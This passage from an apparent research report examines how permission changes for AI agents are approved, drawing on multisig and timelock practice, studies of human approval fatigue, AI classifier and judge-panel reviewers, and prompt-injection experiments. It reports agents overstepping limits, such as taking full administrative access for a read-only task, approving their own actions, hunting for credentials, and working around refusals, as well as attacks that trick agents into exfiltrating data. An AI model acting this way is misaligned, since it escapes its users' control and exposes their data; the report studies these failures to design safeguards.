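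Organisations can also avoid the delay by calling an ordinary change an emergency, as critics accused Scroll of doing when its council lowered the quorum. Some leave the delay at zero, as MakerDAO did at launch so that it could fix bugs quickly.

Evasion is harder to count than late repairs, because an overly broad request looks much like an honest one. An organisation can still track how long requests wait, how many permissions each one contains and what share goes through the emergency route. If requests get broader and emergency use rises after the organisation lengthens a delay, people are probably working around the rule. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to handle emergencies too. That suits colleagues who review code during the working day, but a timelock cannot be that fast and still give outsiders time to read a change and leave.

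## Experiments on whether human and AI approvers catch bad requests

Timelocks and multisigs help much less if the people who read a bad request approve it anyway. Researchers have measured how often this happens by mixing bad requests with ordinary ones. Most experiments test one person or one AI model approving single actions, so they are indirect evidence about permission changes.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

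Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, which asked for their permission as it worked. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about their approvals.

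Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier allows or blocks each action without asking the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, but the article doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

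Anthropic sells the product it tested, and published the results when it made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so approving a dangerous command put nothing of theirs at risk, and a developer protecting real files might check more carefully. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The article does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same test. It does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, so the classifier lets most work through.

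Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Are You Sure?*, that people rarely notice when an agent misleads them. They had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier caught the mismatch. One case doesn't show how often the classifier catches such errors, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

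### Whether fewer, weightier decisions get better scrutiny

Claude Code's users reject 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People may review a decision more carefully when it is rare and covers a lot of work. If so, they might also review permission changes better than single commands.

The comparison can't settle this, because rejection rates don't measure how often people detect dangerous requests. A low rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, as with the change boards that approved over 90% of major changes. Users may also reject a plan because it would build the wrong feature or leave out a detail, and a long plan gives them more to object to. A fairer test would insert dangerous steps into plans, as the vendor did with prompts, and count how many people noticed.

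Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how asking less often could make a system safer. A guard program scores the risk of each action, then either allows the action or sends it to a reviewer. After ℓ requests, the simulated reviewer recognises a dangerous action with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, loses two percentage points with each further one, and from the 65th onwards catches only 20% of dangerous actions.

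Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions. At a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when only 64% of all actions were sent. An attacker can exploit the reviewer's tiredness by burying a malicious request among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless requests.

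Turan's experiment used a simulated reviewer and had no human participants. An AI model supplied most of the risk scores, Turan labelled the actions, and the result comes from the assumed shape of the fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas the testers in the Claude Code experiment caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. If that figure is typical, asking people less often might raise detection from 5% to only about 17%.

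### Rules that people write in advance

People could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this with two other arrangements. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

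One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Decided every action | Model passed routine actions | Wrote rules first |
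|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision until the request came, and then they usually approved it. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

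For access to private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" rather than "never". No task required private information, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, but participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rule. In 56 cases, participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, but their own rule had the assistant ask them about it. They approved 24 of these requests.

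Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone. The gap was 25.0 points among the 94 randomly assigned participants, so the later recruits don't explain it. "Overreach" here means going beyond the task, which is much milder than the dangerous commands in the Claude Code experiment. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed it.

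The results still count against the idea that fewer prompts alone make people careful. Both groups that saw 10 or 11 prompts approved overreach at a higher rate than the group that saw 18. But the sessions all lasted only about 11 minutes, so they provide little evidence about fatigue over weeks. The rates for the rules group also cover only the actions that participants had left to decide later.

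When an organisation forbids certain grants outright, such as letting an agent change its own permissions, a tired approver cannot allow them, whereas a rule that sends them for approval is only as reliable as the approver.

### Showing the effect instead of the agent's description

Approvers can miss a bad request because the approval screen doesn't show what makes it bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to spot the problem.

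The experiment divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on bad requests.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
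| The same facts, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. People took about twice as long with the better screens as with the short description, but an extra 17 seconds hardly matters for a permission change that will wait two days.

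People with the short description refused 45% of bad requests, more than three times the rate in the Claude Code experiment. The rarity of bad requests in that experiment probably explains part of the difference. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites research showing that people who search for rare targets, such as tumours in mammograms, miss a larger share of them. But the tasks also differed. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of bad requests in future studies.

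*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers, using 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. In one version, the model saw only the agent's description of its planned action. In another, it saw a card that separate software had built from the exact action, with the agent's description in a box marked untrusted.

In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an attacker. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks, the refusal rate was 30% with the description and 98% with the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with the description. In most of these refusals, the models cited placeholder text that the researchers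 had used in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

This is strong evidence that the models needed the facts. They all made a mistake about the hidden recipient that resembles the mistakes of the signers at WazirX, Radiant and Bybit, who also relied on a false description.

The study offers less evidence about people, because Kodathala and colleagues used only simulated ones. When the agent lied about its action, a simulated person who believed the agent's words approved just as many attacks with the card as without it. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time, but only 5% after the researchers removed the agent's text. That result follows from how they defined the simulated person, but it is a reason to put the agent's explanation on a separate page. Flooding the approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time, despite limits on the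 number of requests.

Asking approvers to investigate for themselves may not replace a clear display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw the work of AI agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. An approver's confidence, or a record of the checks they ran, is therefore a poor sign of whether they would notice a bad change.

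### Panels of AI judges

Several AI models could review each request and vote. Much of the evidence on such panels comes from tests in which models judge text, and it suggests that the models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and found that their votes were worth about two independent ones. On one dataset, the models' unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges with the same accuracy.

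The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the other two, by as much as 84.2% to 77.7%. But an organisation needs test cases with known answers to find the best judge. Human annotators appeared more independent than the judges. By the same measure, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, which biases the comparison in people's favour.

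Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges by giving each of five small models two different prompts. The judges chose the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206. The formula for the effective number of approvers gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 10 / 2.854 ≈ 3.5

Doubling the panel to 20 judges with the same correlation would raise the number only to 4.1, and the upper limit is about 4.9.

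Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. This effective number measures how independent the judges are, not how good each one is. The three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time on a set of 400 pairs, compared with 60.3% for the ten small judges when ties were counted as wrong.

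Using models from different companies did not make their errors much more independent. On the same 400 pairs, the correlation between errors averaged 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Google models. Between leading and small models it was 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The best three models were still more accurate, though the mixed panel did best on a second dataset.

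The effective number can also rise as a panel gets worse. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim altered a dataset so that one biased subgroup failed together, the estimated effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority vote became less reliable. An organisation should therefore test its panel on known bad requests as well as measure how correlated its errors are.

### Approving bodies made of models and people

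Suppose that two models must both approve a grant. If they wrongly approve bad requests at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation r, both approve a bad request with probability

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Two leading models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both approve 0.64% of bad requests if their errors were independent, but 4.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Replacing one with a small model that is wrong 34% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.07, lowers this to 3.6% because the weaker model makes different mistakes. But if the same error rates apply to good requests, the mixed pair would refuse about 38% of them, compared with 11% for the two leading models. These error rates come from judging pairs of answers, so the figures for real permission requests could be quite different.

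In the Claude Code experiment, human testers added little to the classifier because they approved almost everything. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The formula still counts them as 1.8 independent approvers, because the correlation between their errors was only about 0.09.

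A person can also approve a bad action that a model was right to refer to them. The model in Yan's study sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, who approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action neutrally, so a warning might have changed some answers. Still, a model's refusal protects more if no single person can overrule it. The organisation could require either a second person's agreement or a narrower request that the model accepts.

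Adding more people doesn't necessarily help either. The table shows how many bad requests a group would block if its members decided independently, based on refusal rates from the human experiments. The lowest rate comes from the Claude Code testers, and the others come from the short description and the effect-based screen in the four-screen experiment.

| Each approver refuses | 2-of-3 group blocks | 3-of-3 group blocks | 9-of-12 group blocks |
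|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% of bad requests | 5% | 36% | 7% |
| 45% | 43% | 83% | 87% |
| 76% | 85% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

When each approver misses most bad requests, a 2-of-3 group catches fewer of them than one person would, because two inattentive members can outvote the one who notices. The threshold still protects against a stolen key. If any one of 12 such approvers could stop a change, they would block 83% of bad requests. This is a reason to let individuals object during a delay, though that power also lets one stubborn or hostile person hold up every good change. If approvers tended to miss the same requests, all these figures would move towards the rate for a single approver.

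Approvers may also try less hard when they know someone else has checked. Cymek had people search images for rare targets, alone or in pairs who worked one after the other. The second person spent less time searching when they could see the first person's marks, but neither member reduced their effort when the marks were hidden. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both cases. Multisig software could hide earlier signatures until each member has decided, which would remove one reason to rely on the others.

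### Several people and a delayed change

None of these experiments had several people decide on a permission change that would take effect only after a delay. Most participants decided alone, within seconds or minutes. The rules in Yan's study resembled permission changes because they governed later actions, but one person wrote them and they took effect immediately. It is therefore unknown whether people notice more during a two-day wait or each put off reading the request and assume that someone else will read it.

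An experiment could randomly assign groups of three people to approve grants with or without a two-day delay, and include one bad grant among several weeks of ordinary ones. If the delay doubled the share of groups that stopped the bad grant, from 14% to 28%, an experiment with about 130 groups in each condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take about 780 people, fewer than the vendor hired for the Claude Code experiment.

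## How the permissions of deployed AI agents are changed today

In most current products, the person using an AI agent can widen its permissions alone, and the change takes effect immediately. Some employers restrict what their staff can allow. Two-person approval has existed in ordinary computing for years, but granting an agent more access does not normally require a second approver or a waiting period.

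### Who can widen an agent's permissions

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried out five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to see how users set permissions and how the products applied them.

| Product | How the user widens permissions | How the user takes them back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, a chatbot | Chooses "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Changes the setting |
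| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Grants access to a folder | Cannot do so in the app; new sessions start without the access, but old ones keep it |
| ChatGPT, a chatbot | Approves each action and cannot approve in advance | Has no advance approval to take back |
| ChatGPT agent mode, which controls a remote browser | Has no permission settings for the browser | Has none to change |
| Codex, a coding agent | Approves actions, or turns on an AI reviewer for every tool in the session | Turns the reviewer off |

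Michael and Roesner describe no product that required a second person's approval or a delay before granting a permission. But they studied permissions that individual users set, so they would have missed any approval process a company had built around these products.

A setting can also be less strict than its name suggests. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes approved its own actions, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked first.

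The 21 proposed systems in the same survey do little better. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Nearly all 21 are designed to guard against an agent that makes mistakes or follows hidden instructions, and only one accounts for a malicious user. A designer who trusts the user has little reason to require a second person's approval.

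### One click in Claude Code

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or start other programs, so allowing all Python commands is almost the same as allowing everything. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. The share of active users who had given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell is 48% in the first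 case and about 24% in the second.

Suppose an agent asks to run a Python script that counts the rows in a file, and the user clicks "don't ask again". The saved rule also covers later Python commands, which the user has not seen. One person made this change, and it can apply to the very next command. In multisig and timelock terms, the threshold is 1-of-1 and the delay is zero.

Letting one developer grant an agent permissions immediately is often reasonable. A developer working on a private copy of a project risks mainly their own files, and a two-day wait to run a test would make the agent useless. The risk is greater when many people's agents can reach the same resource. If 200 developers can each let an agent write to a company's production database, the company has in effect set up a 1-of-200 multisig, because any one of them can approve a grant. If each developer has an independent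 1% chance per year of making a harmful grant, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If every grant also needed a colleague's approval, and colleagues stopped half of the harmful ones, the chance would still be about 63%.

The vendor can also change permissions for many users at once. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that in a week auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several plans. This gave the agent more freedom where users had been approving each command, because commands that pass the classifier now run without a prompt. The change was closer to a restriction for users with a broad rule allowing Python commands, because auto mode ignores such rules and checks the commands. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

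The week's notice worked a little like an exit window, since users could choose a different default before the change. Administrators can also set a default for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Central settings mean fewer people can make a careless choice, but they also make an administrator's account more valuable to an attacker.

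### What practitioners say they would grant

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 20.6% said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Only 22.4% refuse blanket permissions and prefer to answer each request.

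The survey nevertheless found that 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it root access, which is full control of the computer. But 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only permissions.

These answers come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they may overstate how careful people are. Broad rules can also let an agent cross a limit without the user noticing. Someone who would never knowingly share a password file may give an agent access to it by allowing all Python commands, if the file is on the same computer and their account can read it.

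Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would read nothing and test the result afterwards. Software that learned from those approvals would turn a choice made under a deadline into a standing rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar error, in which auto mode's classifier sometimes treated approval of one action as covering a later, similar one.

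Refusals can be just as ambiguous. After one interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. Refusing one action leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, but ruling out an approach is a restriction that should last.

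More than half of the respondents wanted finer controls, and a similar share wanted a permanent record of what the agent had done. One interviewee asked for a place that always shows which permissions are active. This would help people find grants that nobody needs any more, like the one Axie DAO forgot to revoke before the Ronin theft.

### When the agent itself changes permissions

Some products guard against an agent widening its own permissions. Claude Code's auto mode has more than 20 default rules about what to block, and one of them covers changes to the agent's own permission settings. An AI classifier applies these rules and can make mistakes. Users can also edit the list.

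PegasusAI Studio, which helps scientists run large computations on shared computers, uses a file's location to decide whether an agent needs approval to edit it (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*). The agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It needs the user's approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its configuration or to a shell start-up file could alter its permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

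Software can check a file's location more reliably than an agent's intentions. But one user can still approve a harmful edit, which takes effect immediately. The agent works under the user's identity and has no access that the user lacks, which limits the damage. So far, the system's users have mainly been the developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. Their case studies show that the approval controls work, but don't measure how often an ordinary user would approve a bad change.

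A rule about the agent's own settings also does not cover permissions stored elsewhere. When Claude chose a full administrator role for the read-only billing task at Anthropic, the permissions belonged to a cloud account. In an ordinary approval prompt, the request might have looked like a routine step, but approving it would have granted far more access than the task needed. If the cloud account had required a second person to approve every new administrator, that person could have stopped the change even if the classifier had missed it.

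An agent can also gain access without anyone changing a permission. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to log in to a service and began searching the computer for other credentials. Any credential it found could have let it do things the user never meant to allow. Auto mode's rules block such searches, but keeping unrelated credentials off the computer is safer because it doesn't depend on the classifier that applies those rules.

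### Two-person rules in ordinary computing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a control called dual authorization in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Software that follows it carries out certain commands only after two authorised individuals approve them. A related control requires two people for changes to selected parts of a system. Each organisation chooses which commands and parts these controls cover.

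Both controls can therefore cover changes to an AI agent's permissions, but only if the organisation lists those changes among the actions that need two people. NIST leaves both controls out of its standard sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation must choose to add them. Neither control imposes a waiting period. NIST also recommends considering the risk of requiring two people when an emergency needs an immediate response. The same problem led protocols to create guardians and security councils.

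Large cloud services offer similar controls for narrower purposes. When Amazon Web Services introduced multi-party approval in 2025, customers could use it to control access to isolated backups. Microsoft's Azure can require extra authorisation for dangerous changes to backups, such as turning off the protection that temporarily keeps deleted copies. An agent that used an administrator's account to try one of these actions would face the same check as a person. But these backup controls don't stop a single administrator from giving an agent write access to a database.

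**Guidance written for agents.** NIST has also proposed a project on how to identify AI agents and control what they may do, described in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and that a demonstration project was still being planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, announces a summary of the comments and still invites feedback. The project has not yet settled who should approve a grant of permissions.

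CISA (2026), a US cyber security agency, released firmer joint guidance on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In one of their examples, a company reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and exploits the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments.

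The agencies also warn about software that checks a permission once at start-up and then keeps using the result. This can weaken a restriction as well as a grant. If a guardian revokes the shop agent's write access at night but the software doesn't check again until morning, the agent can keep writing for hours. The containment time depends on when the software next checks as well as how fast the guardian acts.

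### When AI agents both request and review

A company could meet a two-approver rule by having one AI agent request a permission and another review it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues argue in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that this gives less protection than using two people. Approval by several parties works best when the reviewer knows things that the requester doesn't and makes different mistakes. Agents trained on similar data may share blind spots, and the same malicious text may mislead both.

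At the shop, an attacker might hide an instruction in a customer's message that leads the agent to request write access. A reviewing agent that reads the same message to check whether the request is justified may follow the same instruction, so a single message could produce both of the approvals on record.

Gekker and colleagues base the claim on how such systems work and did not test it, though the correlated errors of AI judges support it. They recommend relying instead on human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification, which mathematically proves that software has a certain property. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services or tools for overseeing agents, and could profit from its recommendations. RAND, a research institute that employs several of the other contributors, had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

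Human review is the weakest of the three recommendations. Gekker and colleagues themselves expect people to tire and approve requests without reading them, and the human testers in the Claude Code experiment added almost nothing to the classifier's protection.

Designers can make an AI reviewer more independent by limiting what it sees. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has opened. A hidden instruction in a file therefore cannot reach the classifier directly. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse at catching overreach when it saw the agent's explanations and command results. Withholding this material reduces the problem of shared inputs, but not of shared training, because the classifier ran on one of Anthropic's own models.

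Gekker and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions that cover one task and end with it, instead of all the permissions of the user it works for. They also suggest letting an agent start work before a reviewer has decided, and undoing the work if the reviewer refuses. A delay would then hold up much less work when software can reverse the change, such as an edit to a copy of a database. This would not be safe for emailing a customer list, because nobody can take the list back once it is sent.

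## Which findings carry over to AI agents, and a worked set of rules

Most products let one person widen an agent's permissions immediately, so a company that wants a second approver or a delay has to write its own rules. Decentralized finance offers the best-documented model, but some of its lessons depend on conditions that don't hold in a company.

### How protocols and companies differ

A protocol's users can often withdraw their money during a delay, which protects them even if nobody can stop the change. A delay protects the shop's customers less, because they don't know that an agent is about to gain write access to their orders, and they can't take back the addresses the shop already holds. They are more like Bonk DAO's members, who could not withdraw the shared treasury and needed somebody with the power to cancel the theft.

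Pending protocol changes are also public, whereas a company's are private, so the company has to assign somebody to read them. Privacy does let a company fix a security hole without first revealing it to attackers. Nobody can buy control of a company's approvers on an exchange either, though approvers who share an employer may find it hard to refuse their boss.

Stolen tokens usually can't be recovered. Oghenekaro and Talmon (2026), on the website for their study of emergency powers, calculate that defenders saved 26% of the $9.6 billion at risk in incidents where somebody could have intervened. By contrast, a company can often revoke an agent's access in minutes and restore a damaged database from a backup, so it needs less delay before changes it can undo.

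Leaked data is the exception, because no backup can undo a leak. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft describes how its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services, had no tool for reading a test screenshot and sent it to a free text-recognition site on the public internet. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a company can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to a live database. That is true of damage to the data, but read access can be enough for a leak.

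Agents also need changes more often than protocols do. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services. If each needed one new permission a week, and two people spent five minutes each on every request, the reviews would take about 217 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than five people. Those reviewers would soon suffer from approval fatigue. The frequency of changes is a strong reason not to send every one to a committee.

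An agent may also have written the request for its own permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. In an early test at Microsoft, an agent's temporary GitHub login expired. The agent, which nobody had attacked, worked out the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new credentials for reuse.

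Such cases favour independent approval, as long as approvers see information the agent didn't write. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a link between Salesforce and NVIDIA software that lets a team member use Slack, a chat program, to approve an agent's own request for more permissions. According to the paper, this may be adequate for a low-risk act within one organisation but is probably inadequate for high-risk ones.

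### Whether to import the safeguards at all

Timelocks and multi-party approval make sense for permission changes because one change can authorise many actions. Write access to the shop's database could permit 18,000 unseen writes in 90 days, so a second approver and a day's wait are a small burden by comparison. At WazirX, Radiant and Bybit, signers each time approved a single disguised change that gave attackers control, and there was no delay in which to reverse it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes similar safeguards for agents, with vetoes for some reviewers and larger, more varied groups of approvers for riskier changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring explicit authorisation whenever an agent's access is widened.

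The argument against delay and multi-party approval is that other protections prevent more harm with less burden. Microsoft argues that if a person must approve every meaningful action, that person is still operating the system one click at a time. It keeps the controls out of the agent's reach by having a program outside the agent's workspace supply a credential that works for only one call, to one destination and for one operation. Anthropic reports that a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

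*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents receive their tasks as text, so software can work out the permissions each task needs, which was never practical for human staff. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. Automated review also did far better than people in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands. Delay, however, can cause harm, as Moonwell found when it had to wait days to correct a false price.

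A phishing exercise at Anthropic provides some of the best evidence on this side. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. A second approver for permission changes would not have helped, because the agent already had all the access it needed. Limits on its file and network access would have stopped the attack.

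But somebody has to set those limits and later change them. Anthropic concedes that sandboxes need a lot of maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Each new configuration is a permission change, and some grant more access than they appear to. Claude Cowork's list of permitted internet addresses included one of Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could use this address to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. Anthropic now suggests treating an entry on such a list as permission for everything the agent can do through that address.

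Expiring permissions have drawbacks too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can outlast its task or expire before the task is finished, and that people who have to renew permissions too often start granting broad ones. Microsoft still requires a person to approve every write, and blocks deletions, while it develops software to judge which changes are safe.

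The case against delay and multi-party approval is stronger for everyday grants. Sandboxes and single-use credentials work at any hour, without the fatigue that affects human approvers, and requiring two managers to approve each grant would add more burden than protection. Both safeguards are easier to justify for the few decisions that set the limits on everyday grants, such as which permissions the software may grant without asking anyone. The more everyday grants a company automates, the more an attacker gains by controlling those decisions.

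### A worked set of rules for the shop

The rules below apply this division to the shop's agent. They are an illustration with invented numbers, not a standard. A database administrator reads the queue during working hours, and software that the agent can't reach enforces the rules. That software never lets the agent edit permissions, no matter who approves.

| Change | Approvers | Delay | Who may cancel | Expiry | Emergency route |
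|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, such as removing write access | Any manager, the database administrator, the security team or the night engineer | None | Nobody, but two managers can lift it | None | Not needed |
| Small reversible grant, such as correcting the status of up to 20 orders | Software, within limits set in advance | None | Anyone who can impose a restriction | End of the task, or 8 hours | Not needed |
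| Large grant, such as write access to the orders table | 2 of 3 managers, after an AI reviewer's check | 8 working hours | Database administrator or security team | 30 days | 2 of 4 senior staff can grant limited access once, for 4 hours |
| Change to the approval rules, such as a shorter delay | 4 of 5: the three managers and the heads of security and finance | 5 working days | Database administrator or security team, but not to prevent their own removal | None, but a yearly review | None; staff can switch the agent off |

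The rule for restrictions is based on incident records. Elem and Talmon found that fixed groups of signers acted fastest. Someone who seizes the power to pause also does less damage than someone who seizes the power to grant permissions. Unlike ZKsync's freezes, the shop's restrictions don't expire, because the agent would regain a power that nobody had reviewed. Staff can correct orders by hand while a restriction is in place.

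**Large grants.** The delay comes from the mathematical model described earlier. Suppose that 0.5% of the large grants that managers approve are bad, and that each bad one would cost $500,000. Every hour that a good grant waits costs $50 in manual work. Harmless test requests show that the database administrator takes four working hours on average to notice a bad one. The best delay is then

T* = 4 × ln(0.25 × 0.005 × 500,000 / (0.995 × 50)) ≈ 10 working hours

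A delay of one eight-hour working day costs only about 5% more and is simpler to administer. Nights and weekends don't count towards the delay because nobody reads the queue then.

The other choices for large grants rest on different kinds of evidence. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each manager, the 2-of-3 threshold leaves a 2.8% chance that the attacker controls enough managers to approve a request. Experiments support showing managers the exact effect of a request, separately from the agent's explanation. The managers are people because AI agents that review each other may share blind spots, as Gekker and colleagues argue. Recon's *The Right Way To Multisig*, practical advice from a firm that audits smart contracts, recommends giving the power to cancel to someone who isn't a signer. The Ronin theft is the reason for an expiry date, but setting it at 30 days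 is a judgement.

**Small grants** take effect without a delay because a delay would do more harm than it prevents, as with the small changes assessed earlier. Recon describes a similar arrangement for protocols, in which one signer can instantly move funds between two contracts chosen in advance, but nowhere else. Parkinson and colleagues suggest shorter time limits for more powerful permissions, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, though these numbers are only illustrative.

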